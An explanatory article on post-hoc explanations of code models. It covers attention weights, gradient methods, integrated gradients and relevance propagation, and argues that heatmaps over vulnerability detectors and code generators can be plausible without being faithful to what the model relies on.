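# Post-hoc explanations of code models and why they can miss what a model relies on

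## Code models, explanations and faithfulness

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input or produces it as output. Some code models classify programs, for example by detecting whether a function contains a security flaw or predicting a name for it. Others generate text, such as the rest of a half-finished program or an English description of a finished one. Both kinds compute their output using millions or billions of numerical parameters, and a programmer who inspected those numbers would learn almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer.

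A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced after training and without changing the model. For code, it usually consists of scores for how much each part of the code, such as a line or a bracket, mattered to the output. These scores can misdescribe the model, and even accurate scores can mislead the person who reads them.

### What goes in and what comes out

Vulnerability detectors are classifiers that look for security flaws. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on such detectors from leading software-engineering and security venues and found that 88% posed the task as a yes-or-no question about a single function. The detector takes the function's text as input and outputs 1 for vulnerable or 0 for not vulnerable. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras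 and colleagues, 2025) writes the detector as ŷ = f(φ(z); θ), where z is the code, φ converts the text into numbers, θ is the set of parameters learned in training and ŷ is the predicted label. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) states that the dominant detectors are transformers pretrained on code. A transformer is a network that processes each position in a sequence using information from the others.

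The label does not show where in the function the flaw is, and the model does not always receive the whole function. The detectors that Pintore and colleagues tested accept at most 510 tokens of code (a token is the unit of text a model reads). Of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable test functions, 426 were longer than that, so the detectors never received the ends of those functions.

Method naming is a classification task with many more possible answers. The model receives the body of a method, which is a function belonging to a class, and returns a ranked list of names. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network for this task on 14 million methods. Given a method that copies an array back to front, the network ranked `reverseArray` first, with a probability of 77%.

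Generators return text of varying length. In code completion, the model receives the start of a program, produces one token, appends it and repeats. In summarisation, it receives code and describes it in ordinary language. A single output may contain hundreds of tokens, and one can ask why the model chose each of them. *TokenScope* (2026) describes practitioners who rely on such models in their daily work and often cannot explain why a model produced a particular token. Researchers have done less to help them than to help users of classifiers. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) reviewed 146 studies of code models in *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* and called for more work on explaining generation.

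### Tokens, syntax tree and dependence

The following Python function accepts a file that a user has uploaded, checks its name and saves it.

```
1  def upload(name, data):
2      allowed = name.endswith(".png")
3      if not allowed:
4          return "rejected"
5      save(name, data)
6      return "saved"
```

The rule comes from Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications*, who discuss a server for users' profile pictures that should accept only `.png` files. A server without such a check has the weakness CWE-434, the entry for unrestricted uploads in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. (A name ending in `.png` is no proof that the file holds an image. The function enforces a rule about names and nothing more.)

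A Python interpreter first splits this text into Python tokens. Line 2 gives eight: `allowed`, `=`, `name`, `.`, `endswith`, `(`, `".png"` and `)`. Extra spaces between them make no difference. A code model has its own tokenizer, which starts from single characters or bytes and merges those that often occur together, so its tokens depend on frequency, not grammar. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) describe a model whose tokenizer split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. When a space was added after the dot, which doesn't change the program's meaning, the tokens became a dot and the whole word, and the model's translation of the program into another language went from wrong to right.

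The problem is worst for punctuation. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) measured how often a punctuation mark in code falls inside a longer token. The rate was at least 50% for every tokenizer and programming language it compared, except for Google's Gemma tokenizer, at 17%. On line 2, the closing quotation mark and the closing bracket may well form one token. Any score for that token then covers both the end of a string and the end of a function call, and nobody can divide it between them afterwards.

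A parser turns the language's own tokens into a syntax tree of the program's statements and expressions. The `if` on line 3 becomes a node with two parts, the condition `not allowed` and the body `return "rejected"`. The call to `save` is a sibling of that node, not a child. Some models take the tree as input instead of the plain text. For example, code2vec uses paths from one leaf of the tree to another.

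Neither view shows directly how one statement affects another. Programmers describe this with two relations, which *Wherefore Art Thou?* (2026), a paper on automatic debugging, defines roughly as follows. One statement has a data dependence on another if changing a value in the other may change a value in the first. It has a control dependence on a branching statement if the branch taken there decides whether the program reaches it. Line 3 has a data dependence on line 2, through `allowed`. Line 5 has no data dependence on line 2, because `save` receives `name` and `data` but not the result of the check. A control dependence protects the server, because the `return` on line 4 ends the function before line 5 can run. If a log message replaced the `return`, the program would save every file, even though its text would look almost the same.

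### Scores, heatmaps and their users

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, contrast post-hoc explanations with built-in ones, which a model produces together with its prediction. Post-hoc methods work from outside on any finished model. Most return attribution scores, which are numbers meant to show how much one part of the input influenced a particular output. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, distinguish methods that alter the input and observe the effect on the model from methods that trace the output back through the network to the input.

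Because programmers think in lines, tools often add up the scores of the tokens on each line. A heatmap then shades each line darker the higher its total. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision than others. That claim can be false, and a reader can't tell from the shading whether it is.

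A developer who learns that a 200-line function is vulnerable wants to know where to look and reads the heatmap as a pointer to the flaw, so a misleading heatmap wastes time. *UntrustVul* (2025) describes a detector's alert on a C function that reads configuration files. The highlighted lines were unrelated to the actual flaw and could have led a developer to study the configuration instead. For generated code and summaries, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, surveyed 37 practitioners about their scoring method and report that it helped the practitioners interpret a model's outputs and make better-informed decisions.

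A researcher auditing a model wants to know what its verdicts are based on. Pintore and colleagues ran detectors on functions whose vulnerable lines were already known, to see whether a correct verdict depended on the flaw or on something else in the function. A heatmap that highlights the flaw by luck may be good enough for a developer, but for an auditor it would be worse than no heatmap.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

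The auditor wants to know what the model relies on. A model relies on a property of the input if changing that property changes its output. If a detector labels the upload function safe, and still does so when `.exe` replaces `.png` on line 2, its verdict does not rely on which extension the check requires, though it may still rely on the presence of a check.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg define it more loosely as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which doesn't specify what one would have to observe. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical reading, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person or matches the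 correct answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was correct.

Two lines of C are enough to pull these apart.

```
char buf[64];
strcpy(buf, name);
```

The function `strcpy` copies text without checking the size of its destination, so copying a name of 64 or more characters into a 64-byte buffer overruns it. A detector that answers "vulnerable" whenever it finds a buffer of size 64, and ignores everything else, would be correct here. A heatmap that shades the number `64` would be faithful to this detector, because changing the number to 65 flips the answer, while replacing `strcpy` with a copy that respects the buffer's size does not. A C programmer would think this heatmap was wrong, since 64 is an ordinary buffer size. The same programmer would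 accept a heatmap that shades `strcpy`, even though the detector ignores that function.

Asking people whether an explanation is good does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heatmaps highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though every heatmap misrepresents what the model did. Ratings of written justifications have the same limit. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), reviewers scored the reasons that general language models gave for their verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.94 out of 2. That is good evidence that the model describes vulnerabilities correctly, but such ratings cannot show whether its verdicts depended on the reasons it gave.

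Comparing an explanation with the known vulnerable lines does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by human-provided correct answers, because those record what the model should have used. They also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, and they call for a way to measure degrees of faithfulness. Researchers have not yet agreed on a measure, so they use proxies such as fidelity scores, which track how the output changes when highly ranked code is removed or kept alone. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem.

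Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation do not together show that a scientific model works the way the phenomenon works. Similarly, a faithful explanation of the imaginary detector above would be a poor guide to what causes buffer overflows.

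### Three kinds of failure

An explanation can mark code that the model does not use. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a naming model still predicted `addItem` when given only the expression `mItems.add();` and stopped predicting it when that expression was removed. Yet none of the five tokens that Integrated Gradients, a well-known scoring method, ranked highest belonged to the expression. This explanation is unfaithful, though the model itself may be sound.

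The explanation may also be faithful and the model at fault, because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) scored the tokens behind the predictions of VulDeePecker, an early neural vulnerability detector, and found brackets, commas and stand-ins for buffer sizes among the most important. Inaccurate scores could also produce that result, but a further experiment makes the shortcut credible. A simple linear classifier that saw only runs of three tokens caught 96% of the vulnerable samples, while VulDeePecker caught 82% at the same rate of false alarms. Risse and colleagues later matched the results of leading detectors with a classifier that used only word counts, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) still finds code models over-relying on statistically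 conspicuous tokens.

When an explanation seems odd, either the model does not reason as people do or the explanation is unfaithful, as Lyu and colleagues observe, and the heatmap alone doesn't show which. Pintore and colleagues give the example of a function whose recorded flaw is a call to `strcpy`. A detector correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but the explanation gave high scores to other lines, notably one with `memcpy`, another copying function. In the detector's training data, `memcpy` appears in 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable samples and `strcpy` in only 36, so it is reasonable to guess that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. The evidence doesn't confirm this, because the scores came from attention weights, which Pintore and colleagues call often unreliable, and the counts don't show how common either function is in harmless code.

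The remaining failure can occur even when the explanation is right and marks the right place, because a score shows where something mattered but not what it was. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe an example from image recognition in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. A heatmap highlighted the eye and the red stripe on a bird's head but didn't show whether the model relied on their colour or their shape. In the upload function, shading on the `if` in line 3 fits equally well with a model that uses the fact that a rejected file never reaches `save` and one that treats any `if` above a `save` as a safety check.

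## Attention weights as explanations of code models

Attention weights are the easiest attribution scores to obtain, because a transformer already computes them to produce its output. They also look like an explanation, because they give the shares in which the model draws on other tokens for each token, and it is easy to read a large share as a large influence on the answer.

### From one head's matrix to a score per line

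A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of token i's query with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights:

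A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k)

Row i of Q is the query of token i, row j of K is the key of token j, and d_k is the length of these vectors. Softmax exponentiates the numbers in a row and divides each result by their sum, so the weights in a row are positive and sum to 1. The entry A_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight in row i.

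*LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) uses attention weights to find vulnerable lines. Its detector is CodeBERT, a transformer pretrained on code, with further training on C and C++ functions. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a function that fills all 512 positions produces 144 matrices of more than 260,000 weights each. To get the one number per line that a heatmap needs, LineVul sums the attention weights for each token, then sums the token scores in each line and ranks the lines by their totals. The idea is that the tokens that contribute most to a "vulnerable" verdict are probably the vulnerable ones.

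Explaining a prediction with attention weights requires choosing which layers' weights to add up. In the first layer, each position holds one token and its place in the sequence, so a weight on position 7 is a weight on token 7. Later layers work on vectors that already mix in other tokens, so a weight on position 7 may concern information from anywhere in the function. But the first layer is also the furthest from the answer, with eleven more layers after it. In their paper, Fu and Tantithamthavorn describe LineVul as adding up scores from all 12 layers, whereas Pintore and colleagues, who wanted to compare their results with LineVul's, describe it as using only the first. Pintore and colleagues computed scores from both the first and the last layer and concluded that the two pick up different correlations.

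Detectors built on CodeBERT usually compute the label from the final vector of a single marker at the start of the input, so in the last layer only that marker's row of attention weights can affect the label. A sum over all rows counts the other 511 just as much. Summing over heads has a similar problem, because it counts a head that follows a variable through the function as much as one that always attends to the next token.

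The direction of the sum matters too. Suppose a program has three tokens and the model has one head.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from token 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Attention from token 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Attention from token 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Column sum | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Length of value vector | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Column sum × length | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.6 | |

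The attention a token gives out (its row sum) is always 1, so tokens can be ranked only by the attention they receive (their column sums). Here, token 1 has by far the largest column sum.

Pintore and colleagues define A_ij as the attention that token i puts on token j, and the score of token i as the sum of A_ij over all j and all heads. Because a token's attention weights sum to 1 in each head, this formula would give every token a score of exactly 12 in a model with 12 heads, and every line a score of 12 times its number of tokens. They presumably swapped the indices in print and computed the column sums, which measure the attention each token receives.

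In models that generate code, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, which biases total attention toward early tokens. The first token can receive attention from every token, but the last can receive it only from itself. If three tokens spread their attention evenly over the positions open to them, the totals they receive are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, although no token is special. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this bias by averaging the five largest weights that a token receives from a limited stretch of the tokens after it.

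Scoring each line by the sum of its tokens' attention weights favours long lines. The upload function from the previous section has 8, 8, 4, 2, 6 and 2 Python tokens on its six lines. If every token received the same attention, the line scores would be proportional to these counts. Line 4, whose `return` keeps a rejected file off the server, would tie for last place because it is short. Dividing each score by the line's token count would remove this bias, but a short line with one heavily weighted bracket could then rank first.

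Even a correct column sum leaves out the value vectors, which the head multiplies by the attention weights. In the table, token 1 receives the most attention, but its value vector has a length of 0.1, so multiplying by the lengths moves it from first place to last. The products are still only a rough guide, since value vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and later layers may not use the result.

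None of these sums uses the label. So when the detector answers "vulnerable", the heatmap shades a token with a large weight the same way whether the token pushed the detector towards that answer or towards "safe".

Fu and Tantithamthavorn nevertheless recommend attention based on their results. In 65% of the vulnerable functions that the detector caught, at least one truly vulnerable line was among the ten with the highest attention scores, compared with 52% to 58% for the other methods they tried. These results are evidence that attention gives plausible explanations, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful, because the detector may not have relied on the lines that scored highest.

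### The dispute of 2019

Researchers working on English text had already argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text in order and build one vector per word. A single attention layer then weights those vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news articles.

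They compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and with the effect of deleting each word in turn. They measured agreement using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Between attention and gradients, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. Gradients and deletion agreed more with each other than either did with attention, with a τ more than 0.2 higher on average.

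The correlations were much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network's vector for a word also carries information about neighbouring words, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the word alone. If so, every transformer layer above the first should have the same problem.

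Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving everything else alone. One model confidently classified a film review as negative, with high attention on the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, favouring the word "was", that produced the same verdict. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that if either set of weights gives the same answer, a heatmap of one of them is a misleading account of why the model gave it.

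Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, but Jain and Wallace had cut that connection and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 weights and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers one of several possible explanations, which is a reasonable defence of the weights but gives an auditor little assurance.

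In one of their own tests, they trained the networks with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network didn't need attention for that task and there is no reason to expect the weights to explain its answers. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks arrived at similar attention weights for short film-review sentences, but for patients without diabetes the weights varied considerably by chance alone, which makes the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found there look less remarkable.

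Another test passed the recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a complete network to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. With these weights, the simpler network scored 0.503. On anaemia notes, however, it did about as well with the original weights (0.931) as with the deliberately different ones (0.932).

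These results show that learned weights often mark informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights contain some measure of importance that does not depend on the model. But a faithful explanation must show what mattered to the model being explained. A word can be informative about diabetes, and useful to a second network, without having decided the first network's answer. After the dispute, the faithfulness of attention weights still had to be tested for each model and task, and neither side had tested it on code or on transformers.

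### Attention in transformers

Transformers make the problem of alternative weights worse in one respect. When an input has more tokens than a value vector has numbers, infinitely many attention matrices can give the same output. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) take up this earlier result and try to defend attention as an explanation despite it. CodeBERT divides vectors of 768 numbers among 12 heads, giving each head 64, so the result applies to any function longer than about 65 tokens.

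As a remedy, Naim and Asher remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They replace each row with the shortest vector that sums to 1 and gives the same output, and call the result efficient attention. All rows with the same output therefore have the same replacement. In experiments on language tasks, they found that original and alternative weights with the same prediction had the same efficient attention, up to rounding, and that swapping one efficient attention for another shifted the prediction.

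They also claim to prove that the new weights are never negative, so that readers can still interpret them as shares. A small example shows that this is wrong. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 0 and −1, and a row of attention is (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The output is −0.97. The shortest row that sums to 1 and gives this output is about (−0.15, 0.33, 0.82). The replacement is still unique, but token 1 now has a negative share, and token 2, which adds nothing to the output because its value is 0, has a third of the attention.

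Naim and Asher also argue more generally that if attention explained nothing, a transformer would do no better than its other layers could without it. That is a good reason to think the attention mechanism matters, but it doesn't show that the size of one weight indicates how much one token mattered.

More recent experiments have changed the attention weights inside generative models. Working with English text, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the pre-softmax scores of all function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. If attention received measured influence, the models' predictions should have changed noticeably, but GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed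 no effect. The larger LLaMA model showed some preliminary signs of harm, and in OPT-1.3B gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Yet the function tokens themselves mattered, at least in some models. Dangal and Shakya found that replacing prepositions with a neutral token worsened OPT-1.3B's predictions more than replacing the same number of other words, at 16 of the 21 distances they tried. They conclude that function tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions rather than through how much attention they receive.

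This is better evidence than a correlation, but it has gaps. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention rose only for tokens five positions back, whereas the lack of effect they report is at distances of 40 to 90. They ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds. They also raised every head's attention to a whole class of tokens, and altering one head's weight on one variable might have a different effect. The result still counts against scores like LineVul's, which add up weights just as indiscriminately.

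### Which code tokens receive attention

In code models, much of the attention goes to tokens that programmers would not consider important. *Beyond Self-learned Attention* (Gesi and Ahmed, 2024) cites earlier work in which attention heads put a lot of weight on the markers that a tokenizer adds at the start and end of the input. These markers aren't part of the program, so a heatmap of the code has to leave them out and shows only how the remaining tokens rank. Dangal and Shakya found a similar effect in text models. When the position 100 tokens back was the start of the text, the smaller LLaMA model gave it more than three times the attention it gave to a token five positions back. A common explanation is that the weights in a row have to sum to 1, so a head must assign weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it.

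Gesi and Ahmed report an earlier finding that, among a program's own tokens, CodeBERT gives more attention to keywords and statements that handle data. In their own study, they added up the attention weights over all layers and heads of three code models, each trained to fill in masked words, recognise duplicate code or translate Java into C#. The models gave more attention to certain elements, including identifiers, modifiers such as `public`, and method signatures, when they were right than when they were wrong. The attention formula printed in the paper divides by the square root of the model's full width (768 for CodeBERT) instead of a single head's width (64), which would make the weights far more even if they computed the weights this way.

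That pattern could mean that attention to identifiers helps, or only that easy programs produce both correct answers and this kind of attention. Gesi and Ahmed then trained models with an added incentive to attend to the favoured elements. Performance rose by up to 3.25%, and the new training corrected up to 28.3% of the wrong predictions. These gains make it more likely that attention to identifiers helps, but training changes all of a model's parameters, so the benefit may have come from changes elsewhere in the network. Improving a model's performance also does not make its heatmaps more faithful.

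Researchers have also tested whether attention follows the structure of a program. They usually treat a head's attention matrix as a network of links between tokens, keep only the links above some threshold, and check how many connect tokens that are closely related in the syntax tree. Several such studies concluded that code models learn syntax. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* how much that conclusion depends on the method.

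The criticised studies kept only attention weights above 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of them. In a function of 300 tokens, this threshold removes at least 99% of the weights whatever the model has learned, because each row of the attention matrix sums to 1 and so can contain at most three weights above 0.3. Most of the remaining links between tokens matched the syntax tree, but they covered only a small part of it.

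Earlier studies added to the problem by picking the heads with the highest precision, meaning the largest proportion of links that match the syntax tree. Anand and colleagues found that these heads often did little more than attend to the next token. In code, the next token on a line is always a syntactic relative, so a head that attended only to the next token would get an excellent score.

Anand and colleagues repeated the analysis on 3,000 Python programs and models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They lowered the threshold to 0.05, where most heads had the best balance between precision and coverage, and chose heads by that balance. The best heads then covered 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations, which connect variables whose values depend on each other. A 2022 study had found that the last two layers represent syntax best, but with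 the new settings the deeper layers of models like CodeBERT did worse than the early ones.

Heads mostly failed to link syntax tokens, such as keywords and brackets, to identifiers, though they linked syntax tokens to one another and identifiers to other identifiers. Anand and colleagues measured this by counting the links they would have to add to or delete from a head's network to turn it into the program's syntax network. Including the relations between syntax tokens and identifiers raised the number of changes per token by a factor of 1.5 to 2. In one program, the keyword `if` attended to the `is` in its condition but not to the variable `ignore` that the condition tested. The upload function contains the same kind of relation, between `if` and `allowed` on line 3.

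Anand and colleagues infer from this that the models cannot determine which path a program will take. Their attention results alone do not support such a strong claim. The percentages describe the best single head in each layer, so relations shared across several heads count as missing. Information can also pass through an intermediate token. If `is` attends to `ignore` in one layer and `if` attends to `is` in the next, `if` can receive the variable's information without attending to the variable itself.

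Anand and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal vectors for a keyword and an identifier were enough to tell how far apart the two are in the syntax tree. The distance is two steps in `if var1:`, for example, and three in `if var1 == var2:`. For GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT trained with data-flow information, the accuracy was 79% at distance two and 49% at distance six. Guessing among the five distances would give 20%. So the vectors hold some of the information that the attention maps seemed to lack, but not enough to tell the distances apart reliably.

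The largest model, a 3.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, had hardly any syntactic relations in the attention of its deeper layers, even though models of that size write better code than the small ones. Anand and colleagues suspect that large models memorise code. It is just as possible that attention maps become a worse guide to what a model has learned as the model grows. The study covers only Python and models far smaller than current ones, so it can't show which explanation is right.

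### Attention as a signal for other tools

Several later tools use attention maps to make predictions. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) presents LOVA, a system that locates vulnerable lines from how a model's attention changes when the model focuses on each line in turn. The paper describes summed attention as a "coarse heuristic" that can rank lines by suspicion but cannot establish which are vulnerable. LOVA instead trains a second network on the attention patterns and reports each line that scores above 0.5.

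Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing a single threshold. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024) builds a series of networks from the same matrix, one for each threshold, and records how their structure changes as the threshold rises. *CodeTD* (2026) applies topological analysis to code generators to detect hallucinated code. In its illustration, the attention map for correct code has strong links between the generated tokens and the prompt, while the map for hallucinated code has weak ones.

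Such tools can work well even if attention is a poor explanation. If a second network can use attention maps to find vulnerable lines, the maps contain information about vulnerabilities, but the first model may have based its prediction on something else. Likewise, weak attention to the prompt may reliably indicate bad code without causing it.

Duan and colleagues come closer to a causal reading of attention. They study generators that write a function for an existing project, where one wrong token can ruin everything after it. In one of their examples, a model had to remove the oldest item from a cache but wrote `self` where `next` belonged, and the rest of the function followed from the wrong operation. They call such tokens critical and estimate that they occur at 5% to 11% of generated positions, depending on the model. They label a token in the training data as critical if the model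 predicts it wrongly or is very uncertain about it, or if later tokens attend to it heavily. They include attention because they reason that an error in a heavily attended token is more likely to spread.

A small classifier learns from these labels to recognise critical tokens during generation, and the system then looks up relevant code from the project. On two benchmarks, the system improved on the best earlier methods by 8.4% and 15.4%. But two of the three labelling rules don't use attention, and the system also searches the project in a new way, so the gains do not show that errors spread along large attention weights. A direct test would change a heavily attended token and a lightly attended one in the same program and compare the effects on the code that follows.

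## Scoring tokens by gradients and by removing code

Gradient and deletion methods score each token by how the model's output would change if that token changed. Gradient methods calculate this from the network's parameters, while deletion methods run the model again on altered code. Unlike sums of attention weights, both kinds of score therefore depend on the output they are meant to explain.

In the formulas below, f(x) is the number the model assigns to the output being explained, such as the probability of "vulnerable". The input x has n tokens, and x_i is the embedding of token i, the vector of several hundred numbers that represents the token when it enters the network.

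### Gradients

The plain gradient score of token i is

∂f / ∂x_i

The gradient measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in x_i. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens. Each gradient is a vector, like the embedding, so it must be reduced to one number for a heatmap. A common choice is the vector's length. *DBR* (2025) uses the length of integrated gradients, described below, to find shortcut words in text classifiers. A length is never negative, so, like an attention weight, it doesn't show which way a token pushed the verdict.

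A token's gradient measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that token's input values, which can differ from how much the token contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar raises the prediction more if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000.

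Multiplying the gradient by the input gives these contributions:

x_i · ∂f / ∂x_i

For embeddings, the score is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is a single signed number. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this score as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for the investment model because its slope is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the slope can change between the actual input and zero, so the estimate can be inaccurate.

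The gradient can be 0 for an input that the output depends on, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x a score of 0, although the output of 1 is entirely due to x. Gradient times input can also give an input too high a score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). When x is just above 10, the output is barely above 0, but gradient times input gives x a score of more than 10.

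Saturation at a detector's output does little harm because it scales every token's gradient by the same factor. If the detector uses a sigmoid function to turn a raw score into a probability p, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. At p = 0.999, every token's gradient shrinks about a thousandfold, but the ranking stays the same. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can reduce one token's score to zero while leaving another's intact.

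### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient over a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, the real input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. In the flat-function example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

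The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is off. This check catches numerical errors, but scores can have the right total and still divide it misleadingly among the tokens.

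The argument for how integrated gradients divides the total among features rests on axioms, such as the requirement that a feature the function doesn't depend on gets a score of 0. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that only integrated gradients satisfies the original axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the argument with four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a certain class. Neither the original axioms nor the new ones determine which baseline a user should choose.

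### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has activation a_i and a connection of weight w_ij to unit j in the next layer, a common form of the rule is

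R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / (Σ_k a_k w_kj + b_j) ] · R_j

where b_j is a constant that the network adds at unit j. (Implementations also add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If one input contributes 3 to a unit and another contributes 1, with no constant, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The relevance that reaches the tokens gives their scores.

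Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule gives exactly gradient times input when every nonlinear unit in the network computes the common function max(0, z), so LRP also suffers from saturation in such networks. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids saturation by passing back differences from a reference input, which serves as a baseline. In effect, it replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit with the average slope between the reference and the actual input.

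Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Any edit to the code affects both networks' outputs in the same way, so the networks rely on the same properties of the code. If their scores differ, at least one set misdescribes that reliance. The scores might still reflect how each network computes its output, but an auditor reading a heatmap wants to know what the network relies on.

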